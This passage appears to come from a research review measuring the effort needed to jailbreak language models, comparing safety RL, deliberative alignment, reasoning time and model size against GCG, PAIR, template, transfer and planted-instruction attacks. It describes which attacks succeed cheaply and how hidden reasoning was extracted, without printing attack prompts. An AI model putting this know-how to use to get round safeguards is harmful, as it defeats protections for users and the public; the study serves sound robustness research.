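STAR-1 and OPSA show the same reversal as SafeRL, with neither RL nor a penalty for refusing. STAR-1 in fact made the model refuse more harmless requests. So the refusal penalty can't be the only way to produce this weakness. But EOPSA also trained on prompts in natural language and didn't lose ground, which means the mismatch alone doesn't produce it either. With 100 prompts, the small gains for ThinkSafe and EOPSA could be chance, while STAR-1's 24-point drop almost certainly isn't. (The GCG in these tests tried to put a harmful answer where the model would normally start reasoning, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with those for SafeRL.)

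A two-by-two experiment would help test whether the mismatch or the refusal penalty matters. Starting from Qwen3-4B, researchers would train with either the simple or the hybrid reward, and with either WildJailbreak prompts alone or a mixture that includes GCG strings. They would then run fresh GCG searches against all four models, for several hundred steps instead of ten. If the mismatch matters, adding the strings should lower GCG's success under both rewards. If the refusal penalty matters, the hybrid reward should leave the model more vulnerable to GCG, whichever prompts it was trained on. The Qwen team has already trained the two models without GCG strings. An even quicker check is to compare the two published models on the first GCG attempt alone, before any search.

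### Unequal protection across kinds of harm

Compute to 50% risk varied widely by type of request. Under template attacks on HarmBench, SafeRL's was about five times as high for harassment and bullying as for cybercrime. On JailbreakBench, it was about three times as high for expert advice, the highest category, as for privacy, the lowest. Some differences would appear by chance, since HarmBench has only about 33 requests per category and JailbreakBench only ten.

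Safety RL also seems to have made the model easier to jailbreak in some categories. The paper's text and figure caption list different ones, but both include cybercrime and illegal activities, where attackers gained more risk per TFLOP against SafeRL than against Qwen3-4B. The JailbreakBench results suggest the same for malware and hacking. SafeRL is much harder to talk into harassment and takes more compute to jailbreak on average, but neither deters an attacker who wants help breaking into a computer.

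Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that safety training data cover some harms over three times as heavily as others, and cite *SORRY-Bench* (2024). That study found an imbalance of nearly three to one in ten earlier datasets for *testing* models, but it doesn't describe the prompts that trained SafeRL. Fraud was among the best-covered categories in those datasets, yet fraud and deception is one of the JailbreakBench categories where SafeRL did worse. WildJailbreak is public, so counting its prompts by category would test the idea better.

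The reward may matter more than the counts. A model can turn a request for a bullying message into harmless advice on settling a dispute. With cybercrime, an informative answer that stops short of full instructions may still help an attacker, and a reward that discourages refusal pushes the model towards such answers. This explanation is speculative, but repeating the category breakdown on the version trained with the simple reward would test it.

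### Safety RL compared with supervised fine-tuning

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) compared SFT, DPO and RL by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with each method, using the same prompts and matched training compute. The Qwen3 pair doesn't provide this comparison. They also dealt with over-refusal differently from the Qwen team. They gave the model full reward for refusing harmful requests, but also trained it on harmless and ambiguous prompts where they rewarded it for being helpful.

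RL without reasoning did better than SFT with reasoning under PAIR but worse under GCG. RL with reasoning did best under both. When the reasoning kept its proper format, the RL model resisted 94.5% of PAIR attacks and 92.8% of GCG attacks, compared with 73.0% and 82.7% for the SFT model. RL's lead was about twice as large under PAIR, which uses natural language, as under GCG, which uses gradients. This resembles the SafeRL pattern, except that here RL also helped against GCG.

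Results on fixed prompts are less favourable to RL. Liu and colleagues compared SFT on the STAR-1 dataset with GRPO, a standard RL algorithm, on three models. SFT gave the higher average safety score on two of them (88.3% against 83.7%, and 92.0% against 85.4%), while RL was ahead on Qwen3-4B (95.1% against 92.8%). RL had an advantage in this comparison, because the same classifier supplied its reward and graded the test. However, the SFT models refused more harmless requests (13.2% against 7.4% for Qwen3-4B). *Beyond SFT* (2025) reaches a conclusion more favourable to RL, mainly because the results of SFT depended so heavily on its data. The STAR-1 examples improved safety, while two other datasets did little or made it worse.

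All three studies report the share of prompts or attacks that a model resisted. None of them measured how much an attacker would have to spend, which might still be higher against the model with the lower score.

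## Models trained to reason before they answer

In Kim and colleagues' comparison, a model that reasoned before it answered was the most resistant to both PAIR and GCG. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before its answer. Developers hoped this would make jailbreaks harder, since the model might detect while reasoning that a request is a trick.

A model trained to reason before it answers can differ from an ordinary one in three ways. Reinforcement learning has made it good at reasoning, safety training may have taught it the developer's rules so that it can apply them while it reasons, and it uses more computation on each answer. These differences can affect the effort a jailbreak takes in different ways, and most studies vary only one or two of them.

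### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes the o1 family as models trained with reinforcement learning to perform complex reasoning. The safety rules came from a separate method, which Melody Guan and colleagues introduced in OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024). It has four steps:

1. The developer trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. The model receives safety-related prompts along with the text of the relevant rules, and writes its reasoning and an answer to each. A second model, which also has the rules, scores the results, and the developer keeps the good ones.
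3. The developer deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains. The reasoning still refers to the rules, so the model learns what they are and how to apply them without having them in the prompt.
4. Reinforcement learning follows, with the second model's scores as the reward.

Earlier methods used written rules only to label or rank answers, which left the model to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time at both refusing jailbreaks from the StrongREJECT test set and answering the harmless questions in XSTest. If o1 had only become more cautious, it would have refused more of the harmless questions too. But o1 differed from GPT-4o in all three ways, so the comparison can't show how much the rules contributed.

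The jailbreaks in that test were also old. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Deliberative Alignment* that people had designed them against models without this training. He expected new attacks aimed at the chain of thought, and these came within a year. Fortune (2025) reported on one that hides harmful commands among the model's reasoning steps and succeeded more than 80% of the time in some tests.

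OpenAI's method needs a set of rules, but researchers who wanted to copy it had no published set to use. *STAR-1* (2025) therefore sets out policies for eight categories of harm, drawing on AI companies' usage policies, and provides a dataset of 1,000 examples of reasoning about them. Training on this dataset made Qwen3-4B more resistant to PAIR but less resistant to GCG in Liu and colleagues' tests. *STAIR* combines training in safety reasoning with a search over several candidate answers. With a Llama model, it scored 0.88 on StrongREJECT, 0.15 above the best alternative. Some of that gain may come from the search, which uses extra computation at answer time.

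Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used seven reasoning models to teach six smaller models that didn't reason. Larger teachers gave safer answers themselves but didn't reliably produce safer students. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, many prompts that had drawn an unsafe answer got safe ones more than half the time. The unsafe answers also resembled what the student would have written before the training, in both its word probabilities and its internal activations. Picking the answer that least resembled the student's earlier behavior cut attack success by 28% to 35% on average across three test sets, but it required generating eight answers and lowered accuracy on general tests. Without that filter, an attacker can exploit the inconsistency by asking again.

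### Thinking time against attacker effort

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied the computation that two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, used at answer time. They did this by requesting different amounts of reasoning, without training the models further. At each level they also varied the attacker's effort. Depending on the attack, they measured effort by the length of a prompt full of examples, the number of tries by a helper model (up to 25), the number of steps in a gradient search or the number of malicious instructions planted in a web page. This gave them a success rate for each combination of attacker effort and requested reasoning.

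Most of the tasks had an unambiguous right answer. In one group, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. When the attacker used long prompts full of examples, more effort raised the attack's success rate, but for any fixed amount of effort, the rate fell towards zero as the model spent longer thinking. The success rate of instructions planted in web pages fell in the same way in most settings.

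The gradient attack was unrealistically strong because it let the attacker freely set the numerical vectors that represent tokens, instead of choosing actual tokens. More thinking helped the model resist the attack on nearly every task, but the attack almost always worked when the attacker controlled enough of these vectors.

None of these tasks is a jailbreak in the usual sense, since the attacker isn't after harmful content. Results on harmful requests were mixed. The researchers combined 60 such requests with 35 known jailbreaks and scored the worst tenth of the responses to each request. Safety rose almost steadily with thinking time. But a helper model that rewrote the requests in response to refusals, much as PAIR does, succeeded within a few tries at every thinking time tested.

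Zaremba and colleagues attribute this result to the grader. The helper usually began by removing the harmful intent from the request, and OpenAI's policies may allow an informative answer to what was left. The same problem affected PAIR in the Tülu 3 tests. If they are right, the result isn't evidence either way about whether thinking works against refinement attacks.

Forty human testers provided the most direct measure of the effort a jailbreak takes. They attacked o1-preview without knowing which of five levels of thinking it was using. They looked for prompts that produced prohibited content in four categories, such as extremism and illicit behaviour, until they had 20 successes at each level. The researchers then tried each successful prompt at the other four levels.

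| Thinking level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The average number of attempts doubled from the lowest level to the highest. These averages are rough because each level had only 20 successes. If every attempt at a level had the same chance of success, the standard error would be about 2 attempts at level 1 and 5 at level 5. The difference between levels 1 and 5 is probably real, but the middle three levels are indistinguishable. Doubling the attempts is a useful gain, but it falls far short of the near-zero success rates on arithmetic.

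The gain would look much larger if it were measured in computation, but this would be misleading, as it is with bigger models, because each attempt takes more computation whether or not it is less likely to work. A model with 8 billion parameters uses 4 TFLOPs to write a 250-token answer, and 16,000 tokens of reasoning would add 256 TFLOPs. A template attempt that took 36 TFLOPs would then take 292, even if it worked just as often.

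An attacker may also be able to change how long the model reasons. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that got o1-mini to cut its reasoning short, which made other attacks more successful. The prompt worked less well on o1-preview. At every level but the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than on the median case. The model sometimes got stuck in unproductive loops, so a longer chain of thought on a particular prompt doesn't mean a safer answer.

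### Reasoning that the attacker can read

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, also varied only thinking time, but on twelve open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached its budget, they cut off the reasoning and prompted for a final answer. If it stopped early, they added the word "Wait" to keep it going.

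The results agree with OpenAI's if only the final answer is judged. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions at the smallest thinking budget and about 75% at the largest, and its success rate at keeping a secret rose from about 60% to 80%. In both tasks, the prompt told the model what to protect or ignore. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests at every budget, so thinking time made little difference there. Those requests came from SORRY-Bench and carried no jailbreak, so the result doesn't measure how many attempts a persistent attacker would need.

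The results changed when Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning instead of the answer for harmful material. As its reasoning budget grew, one 14-billion-parameter model's robustness against planted instructions fell from about 90% to under 20%. On harmful requests, robustness fell by 20% to 40%. They explain this with the formula for repeated attempts, treating each token as an attempt. If every token has a one in ten thousand chance of being harmful, a chain of 100 tokens has about a 1% chance of containing a harmful one, and a chain of 16,000 has about an 80% chance. The formula probably overstates the danger for harmful requests, because a model that has settled on refusing may have almost no chance of producing anything harmful afterwards. Part of the effect is also true by definition, since a longer chain still contains any harmful text that appeared earlier.

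The two studies therefore don't conflict. Zaremba and colleagues scored only what a user of a hosted model would see, while an attacker who downloads an open model can read everything it writes. If the model works out the details of a crime in its chain of thought before refusing, the attacker already has what they wanted. Hiding the reasoning helps, but attackers can sometimes extract it. Wu and colleagues cite a competition in which participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

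### Reasoning switched on and off

Researchers can turn thinking on or off in Qwen3 models, so they can compare the two modes without changing the weights. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, compared them on standard harmful requests. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) used 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak. The table gives the percentage of answers that each study's judge labelled unsafe.

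| Study | Qwen3 size | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latif and colleagues | 0.6 billion | 47.1 | 52.8 |
| Latif and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 31.7 | 40.8 |
| Latif and colleagues | 4 billion | 16.4 | 18.9 |
| Latif and colleagues | 8 billion | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | 8 billion | 35.4 | 41.4 |
| *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | 14 billion | 32.3 | 35.6 |
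| *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | 32 billion | 30.9 | 41.5 |

Thinking made every model less safe, although the 1.7-point difference in the fourth row could be chance. Other tests found a much larger effect on the 8-billion-parameter model. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), its safety rate was 75.6% without thinking and 52.0% with it. *SafeRBench* (2025), however, found that thinking made mid-sized Qwen3 models safer and made only the smallest and the largest, which has 235 billion parameters, riskier.

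R1-Onevision, a model that reasons about images and text, shows the same pattern as Qwen3. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026), jailbreaks against it succeeded 69% of the time with normal thinking, 62% with thinking suppressed and 58% with it shortened.

*Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that hybrid models still do some reasoning in their answers when thinking is turned off, so these comparisons may understate the difference reasoning makes.

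VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a large hosted model, reports that planted instructions hijacked the model in a web browser in 0.5% of attempts with thinking on and in none with it off. The tests covered 129 environments, and these rates are with safeguards on. The difference is tiny, but it runs against both thinking-time studies, which found that more thinking helped against this kind of attack.

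Latif and colleagues also tested the effect of reasoning training itself, which can't be measured by switching thinking on and off in a model that already knows how to reason. They compared twelve saved versions of OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters, some of which had gone straight from base model to reinforcement learning on one type of task. On SORRY-Bench, the base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of requests, compared with 35.1% after training on mathematics, 25.7% after code, 10.3% after instruction following and 55.7% after general tasks. On a second test set, mathematics training made the model slightly less safe than the base. Learning to reason thus has no consistent effect on refusals, and the choice of training tasks seems to matter more. The low figure for instruction following also counts against the idea that RLVR weakened Tülu 3 by making it more obedient, unless that version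 of OLMo gave fewer unsafe answers only because it was worse at answering.

OLMo 3 also comes in two fully trained versions, one that reasons before answering and one that answers directly. The reasoning version gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 3.9% for the direct version. Their training data differed, so reasoning may not be the cause.

### How early the model decides

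Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, offer a reason why thinking changes so little. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would refuse, using the model's internal activations at the first token of its reasoning. Across four open models, the classifier ranked a refusal above a compliant answer 84% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also cut off each chain of thought after a fifth of its length and sampled several endings from that point. The endings almost always agreed, roughly as often as they would if 19 in 20 had the same outcome.

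If the decision comes that early, a budget of 16,000 tokens can change little, which fits the flat results on harmful requests. Turning thinking on left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where it changed the outcome, three of the models answered more requests, both harmful and harmless. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, refused more of both, and no model both refused more harmful requests and answered more harmless ones.

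Training on safety reasoning had mixed results. Training on STAR-1's examples cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with a difficult set of harmful prompts from 86.9% to 41.0%, but raised its refusals of harmless prompts from 6.0% to 45.5%. The same examples raised GPT-OSS-20B's compliance with harmful prompts from 26.5% to 71.7%. Evidently, teaching a model to reason about one set of rules can weaken its existing ability to refuse harmful prompts.

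McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, propose that extra computation helps only if the model can still follow instructions under attack, which depends on how closely its training resembled the attack. Their evidence comes from images. They told three models to ignore the text in a picture, then ran a gradient attack to make them repeat it. The instruction made the attack much harder on a model with extensive adversarial training but made little difference on a moderately trained one. The attack still succeeded on a model with no such training. The idea also fits an OpenAI result in which images altered to fool another company's model fooled a version of o1 46% of the time, and still did so 39% of the time at the longest thinking time shown.

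Zaremba and colleagues have a different explanation for harmful requests: the rules are too vague for more thought to settle what they forbid. In their tests, thinking helped o1 keep to OpenAI rules chosen for being unambiguous, even when the attacker could write the whole prompt. This suggests that vagueness is the main obstacle for o1. It may not be the main obstacle for open models with weaker safety training, because clearer rules would help only if those models still followed them under attack.

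## Three sizes of one model under gradient and template attacks: Qwen2.5

A larger network, like longer reasoning, adds computation to every answer. To see how size affects the effort a jailbreak takes, Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5-Instruct, an older generation of Qwen models, at 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used the same attacks, judge and ten-attempt limit as for Tülu 3. They say the alignment method was the same at all three sizes, though it may well teach a very small model less.

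These are the HarmBench results, with compute to 50% risk in TFLOPs and success rates for ten attempts.

| Attack and measure | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | Increase, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG: compute to 50% risk | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 20 times |
| GCG: success rate | 99% | 81% | 73% | |
| PAIR: compute to 50% risk | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 2.5 times |
| PAIR: success rate | 99% | 97% | 97% | |
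| Template: compute to 50% risk | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 2.8 times |
| Template: success rate | 99% | 98% | 94% | |

JailbreakBench gave almost the same increases, 19.8 times for GCG and 2.7 times for templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that growing from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters protects a model strongly against GCG but leaves it nearly as vulnerable to templates. The conclusion about GCG depends heavily on how the study counts, and it matters less to an attacker, who can simply use templates.

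### How much of the increase is resistance

The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest (the model names give rounded sizes). Its size can therefore increase the compute needed for each gradient attempt by a factor of at most about 15. With that increase, a 20-fold rise in total compute requires only about 1.3 times as many attempts (20/15).

The number of attempts must have risen by a factor of more than 1.3, because the judge costs the same whatever the target's size, and so the cost of an attempt rises by a factor of less than 15. Under templates, the judge accounts for most of the cost of an attempt, so that cost hardly changes with the target's size, and nearly all of the 2.8-fold increase could come from extra attempts. Because network size largely explains the 20-fold increase but hardly contributes to the 2.8-fold one, the two figures are a poor measure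 of how much better the larger model resists each attack.

We need the compute per attempt to separate its effect from that of the number of attempts, but the token lengths in the paper don't give a usable estimate. Ehghaghi and colleagues put the judge's input at 1,800 to 2,200 tokens. At 2,000 tokens, one verdict from the 8-billion-parameter judge takes 32 TFLOPs, but they report 22.8 TFLOPs for the entire template attack on the largest Qwen2.5 model. The gradient figures have the same problem. One GCG step on an 8-billion-parameter model should take about 210 TFLOPs for the search alone, but the published figure for the Tülu 3 base model is 59.3 TFLOPs.

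The errors are consistent with every stated length being four times too large. If so, a template attempt on an 8-billion-parameter model takes 9.0 TFLOPs and a GCG attempt takes 61.4. The published figures for the Tülu 3 base model are 9.2 and 59.3, and they should be close to the compute for one attempt because the model complied with nearly every request at the first attempt. An English token averages about four characters, so the stated lengths may be in characters, although the paper describes them as exact token counts. The judge's input limit also suggests this, because 2,500 characters of prompt and answer plus brief instructions don't add up to 2,000 tokens. The token counts in the code repository named in the paper would confirm or rule out this explanation.

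With the lengths divided by four, the HarmBench costs split roughly as follows. These are estimates from the published figures, not results from the paper. They count the largest model as 7.5 billion parameters to match the 15-fold difference in size.

| Estimate | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG: price of one attempt (TFLOPs) | 11.3 | 28.0 | 58.1 |
| GCG: average attempts per request at 50% risk | 1.8 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
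| Template: price of one attempt (TFLOPs) | 8.1 | 8.4 | 8.9 |
| Template: average attempts per request at 50% risk | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

On these estimates, jailbreaking the largest model takes about four times as many GCG attempts as jailbreaking the smallest, and about two and a half times as many template attempts. Size still helps more against GCG than against templates, but by a factor of about 1.5, compared with seven based on the published totals. Most of the extra resistance to GCG appears between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. The smallest model barely refused anything, so that increase partly reflects whether a model has learned to refuse at all.

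The estimates are rough because the study records risk only after 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 attempts, so an attack that passes 50% at the seventh attempt counts as passing it at the eighth. The published compute for PAIR on the smallest model, 15.5 TFLOPs, is also inconsistent with the template result. Both attacks open with the same plain request, so if one attempt was enough for templates, it should have been enough for PAIR, at about 10 TFLOPs.

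The success rates are better evidence because they don't depend on the resources an attempt takes. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of requests for which all ten attempts failed rose from 1% to 27% under GCG, but only from 1% to 6% under templates. Success rates close to 100% hide real differences in how often a single attempt works. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 99% success rate after ten attempts would mean a 37% chance per attempt. For the largest model, the chance would be 12% under GCG and 25% under templates, reductions of two thirds and one third. Between 3 and 7 billion parameters, the reduction would be about a fifth for GCG and a quarter for templates, so there is no sign that further growth would help the defender more against GCG than against templates.

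### A short gradient search

Ten attempts cover most of the template framings but only the start of a gradient search. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) tests an attack that also edits a string of tokens step by step, but without gradients. The attack first succeeded after an average of 12 steps against Vicuna, an early open chatbot, 22 against a Qwen model, 61 against Llama 3 and 173 against Llama 2. An attacker who has the weights has no reason to stop at ten, and a test that stops there makes a model that needs a longer search look more resistant than it is.

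Longer searches may erase much of the difference. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) trained a Llama model on increasing amounts of data to avoid one forbidden output. More data made GCG's search harder, but the attack always succeeded when it ran for more steps. The experiment varied training rather than model size, so it only suggests what might happen with larger Qwen2.5 models.

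These GCG runs took only one to three minutes per request on models from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, so the time rose about threefold while the computation rose twentyfold. Full-length searches take longer. *One Leak Away* (2025) measured about ten minutes per prompt on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), which introduced PAIR, reports 1.8 hours for GCG at its default settings on an A100, a data-centre card, and 34 seconds and less than three cents for PAIR. If the card rents for a dollar or two an hour, even the 1.8-hour search costs no more than about four dollars. GCG is expensive compared with a template, but at this scale the expense wouldn't deter anyone who wanted the answer.

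Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a longer search in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, using 200 steps of GCG, and found that the success rate fell more steeply with model size. It was 62.6% on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, 39.9% on a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and 4.0% on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. They suggest that the search is harder in a larger network because the function GCG tries to minimise has a more complicated shape.

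But comparing three models from three developers can't isolate the effect of size. Their safety training differs, and GPT-OSS-20B reasons before it answers, which may weaken an attack on the opening words. When Tan and colleagues replaced the usual harmful requests with harmful coding tasks, the rates were 66.1%, 63.4% and 12.3%, so the 1-billion-parameter model lost almost all of its advantage over the smallest.

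Both studies tested the 0.5-billion-parameter model, and their results are hard to reconcile. Ehghaghi and colleagues broke it on 99% of requests in ten steps, while Tan and colleagues broke it on 62.6% in 200 steps. The studies used different requests, but the difference in scoring probably matters more. Ehghaghi and colleagues judged the answer after every step and counted a request as broken if any of the ten answers failed. Tan and colleagues used a stronger judge, GPT-4o. When they instead counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, their figure rose to 93.3%.

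### Why templates work at every size

Templates seem to need so little computation partly because the count leaves out the work of writing them. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) notes that a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks would register as an attack with no computation. Somebody spent time devising the framings, but every later attacker can reuse them without repeating that work.

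They also exploit weaknesses that a larger network doesn't remove. The template attack comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which traces jailbreaks to two failures of safety training.

Wei and colleagues call the first "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims usually agree. A jailbreak can make them conflict by adding an innocent-looking instruction that the model can't follow if it refuses. To check that the instruction caused the harmful answers, Wei and colleagues replaced it with a neutral or opposite one in two of their attacks on GPT-4. Harmful answers fell from 22% of requests to 6% in one case and from 25% to none in the other.

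This conflict comes from the training objective. The usual objective rewards safe and helpful answers but also penalises the model for moving too far from the text predictor it started as, so safety competes with the other aims throughout training. A larger model trained in the same way has the same conflict, and it is also better at following instructions, which is the ability these framings rely on.

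Mismatched generalization is the other failure. Pretraining covers far more varied text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form, such as a text encoding, without having learned to refuse requests in that form. Greater size can make this worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the smaller of two OpenAI models in the study, gave harmful answers to 3% of encoded requests, and 91% of its answers were too confused to classify. GPT-4 understood more of the requests and gave harmful answers to 34%.

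Role-play attacks moved in the opposite direction, with the most effective one succeeding on 97% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% against GPT-4. An attacker free to choose among all the attacks would do equally well against either model, because at least one worked on every request. The test had only 32 requests, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 more heavily for safety as well as making it larger. Still, the results show how size can change which framing works without much changing the effort the easiest one takes.

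Something similar may have happened with Qwen2.5. Of the eight framings Ehghaghi and colleagues used, six rely mainly on competing objectives and two encode the request. The smallest model probably couldn't decode the encoded requests, which would waste a quarter of the random draws against it. A larger model might resist more of the role-play but be able to decode the requests. The published results pool all eight framings, so testing this would require sorting the successful attempts by framing.

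A developer could also train a model to refuse six of the attack's eight framings and see little change in the success rate after ten attempts. Suppose the model always refuses those six and the plain request, but always complies with the other two framings. After the plain request, the attack picks a framing at random nine times, and the chance that it never picks one of those two is 0.75⁹, or about 8%. The attack would therefore succeed on about 92% of requests, close to the 94% recorded for the largest Qwen2.5 model.

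### Known templates and newer models

Developers can nearly eliminate the remaining vulnerability too, at least to known framings. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tried six fixed disguises, including encodings and role-play, on 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful. Of 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 17 against its Fable 5. Even if every success involved a different request, the attacks worked on only 1.0% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5. The 94% for Qwen2.5 therefore can't be used as an estimate for the newest large models.

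The near-zero rates could reflect training against published templates rather than model size, since developers have had years to do such training. Claude v1.3, a much older model, shows that it can work against role-play attacks. In tests by Wei and colleagues, the model resisted all of them, including ones that worked on GPT-4 more than half the time. But for every request, at least one other attack got a harmful answer. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on the same idea with compound attacks, based on the hypothesis that techniques a model resists separately can work when combined. Developers can't train against every combination because there are far more combinations than single framings.

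New wordings can also make a model vulnerable again. When an attacker model rewrote each request once as a persuasive appeal, without feedback from the target, Franco confirmed harmful answers to 0.4% of requests with Fable 5 and 7.6% with its successor, Fable 5.1. A newer attacker model wrote the appeals for Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the increase. Even so, a model that resists fixed templates almost perfectly can still be vulnerable to a single attempt with a different reframing.

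Greater ability also helps the attacker because a more capable model's answers lose less quality when it is jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's models on multiple-choice science questions inside 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1% of its normal score on average, while Opus 4.6 with the most thinking lost 7.7%. Part of the difference came from reading the questions, since Opus 4.5 decoded four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

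Zhu and colleagues' results mean that a cipher which spoils a small model's answers may barely affect a large model's. Wei and colleagues expected this in 2023, when they argued that safety training has to extend to every new ability a larger model acquires. The results don't mean that larger models are easier to jailbreak, because Zhu and colleagues measured how well the models answered, not how often they refused.

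### Transfer from a small surrogate

A gradient step takes more compute on a large model, but an attacker can avoid this by searching on a small open model, the surrogate, and transferring the resulting attack to the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B as the target, standing in for a closed model. After ten steps, the attack had succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. Success rose during the first few steps of the search and then levelled off.

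The paper's description of the models gives the surrogate as the 8-billion-parameter DPO version of Tülu 3, but its results refer to the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The difference matters because searching an 8-billion-parameter surrogate takes at least as much compute as searching the target. The reported numbers fit the smaller model. Average efficiency on HarmBench was 0.0049 per TFLOP, and the average risk can't exceed the final 15%, so the attack used at most about 31 TFLOPs per request. A single GCG attempt on the Tülu 3 base model takes nearly twice that.

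It is less certain that the strings had any effect. In the tests by Latif and colleagues, Qwen3-8B gave unsafe answers to 18% to 20% of harmful requests with no attack. Those tests used different requests and a different judge, but a transfer rate of 15% could be no better than sending the requests without the strings. A fair test would send the target the same requests with random strings of the same length, and the paper doesn't report one.

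The early plateau fits this doubt. The smallest Qwen2.5 model is jailbroken after an attempt or two, and the study's general procedure stops an attack at the first success. If the transfer runs did the same, most of the strings would have been almost entirely filler when the search ended. A surrogate that is harder to jailbreak would require a longer search, which would take more compute but might yield strings that work better on other models.

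Even if the transfer result is accepted as reported, transfer wasn't the most efficient use of computation. Template attacks succeeded on half the HarmBench requests against Qwen3-4B, a smaller model related to the target, using 21.2 TFLOPs per request.

### Success curves that level off

*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026), a larger study, supports the ranking of the attacks. It compared four kinds of attack across several model families and sizes: optimization, rewriting by a language model, sampling many candidates and keeping the best, and genetic search, which mutates and recombines prompts. Wang and colleagues also measured effort in floating-point operations, and found that prompting attacks tended to achieve more success per operation than optimization attacks.

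To find the reason, the study also started both kinds of attack from the same prompt and compared the next change each one made. The rewritten prompts made more progress. This makes sense because GCG changes one token at a time, while a language model can rewrite the whole request. The prompting attacks were also harder to detect, so an attacker in this study didn't have to trade efficiency for stealth.

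To summarise each attack, Wang and colleagues fitted a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then flattens. In its simplest form,

success = *S* × (1 − e^(−*C*/*k*))

where *C* is the computation spent, *S* is the ceiling that success approaches and *k* sets how quickly it gets there. Success reaches 63% of the ceiling when *C* equals *k*, 86% at twice that and 95% at three times.

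The constants *k* and *S* correspond to two kinds of protection. If a larger model raises *k*, the attacker needs more compute but still succeeds in the end. If it lowers *S*, the attack fails on some requests no matter how much compute the attacker uses. Either change can raise the compute to 50% risk, so that measure does not distinguish between them.

On Qwen2.5, the template attack's ceiling is at least 94% at every size, so the larger models gained mostly a higher *k*. The transfer attack on Qwen3-8B instead has a low ceiling, which it reached almost at once. For GCG on the largest Qwen2.5 model, ten attempts are too few to tell a low ceiling from a high *k*. The attack failed on 27% of requests. It might have succeeded on them by the hundredth step, in which case size only delayed it, or it might never have succeeded. Running several hundred steps on each of the three sizes would show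 which, and by the timings above that would take one graphics card a few weeks at most.

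## Size and training compared across dozens of models

The three Qwen2.5 models had the same developer and much the same training, so size was the main difference between them. Models from different developers differ in many ways at once, but tests of dozens of models still give a rough idea of whether size or training has more effect on how much effort a jailbreak takes.

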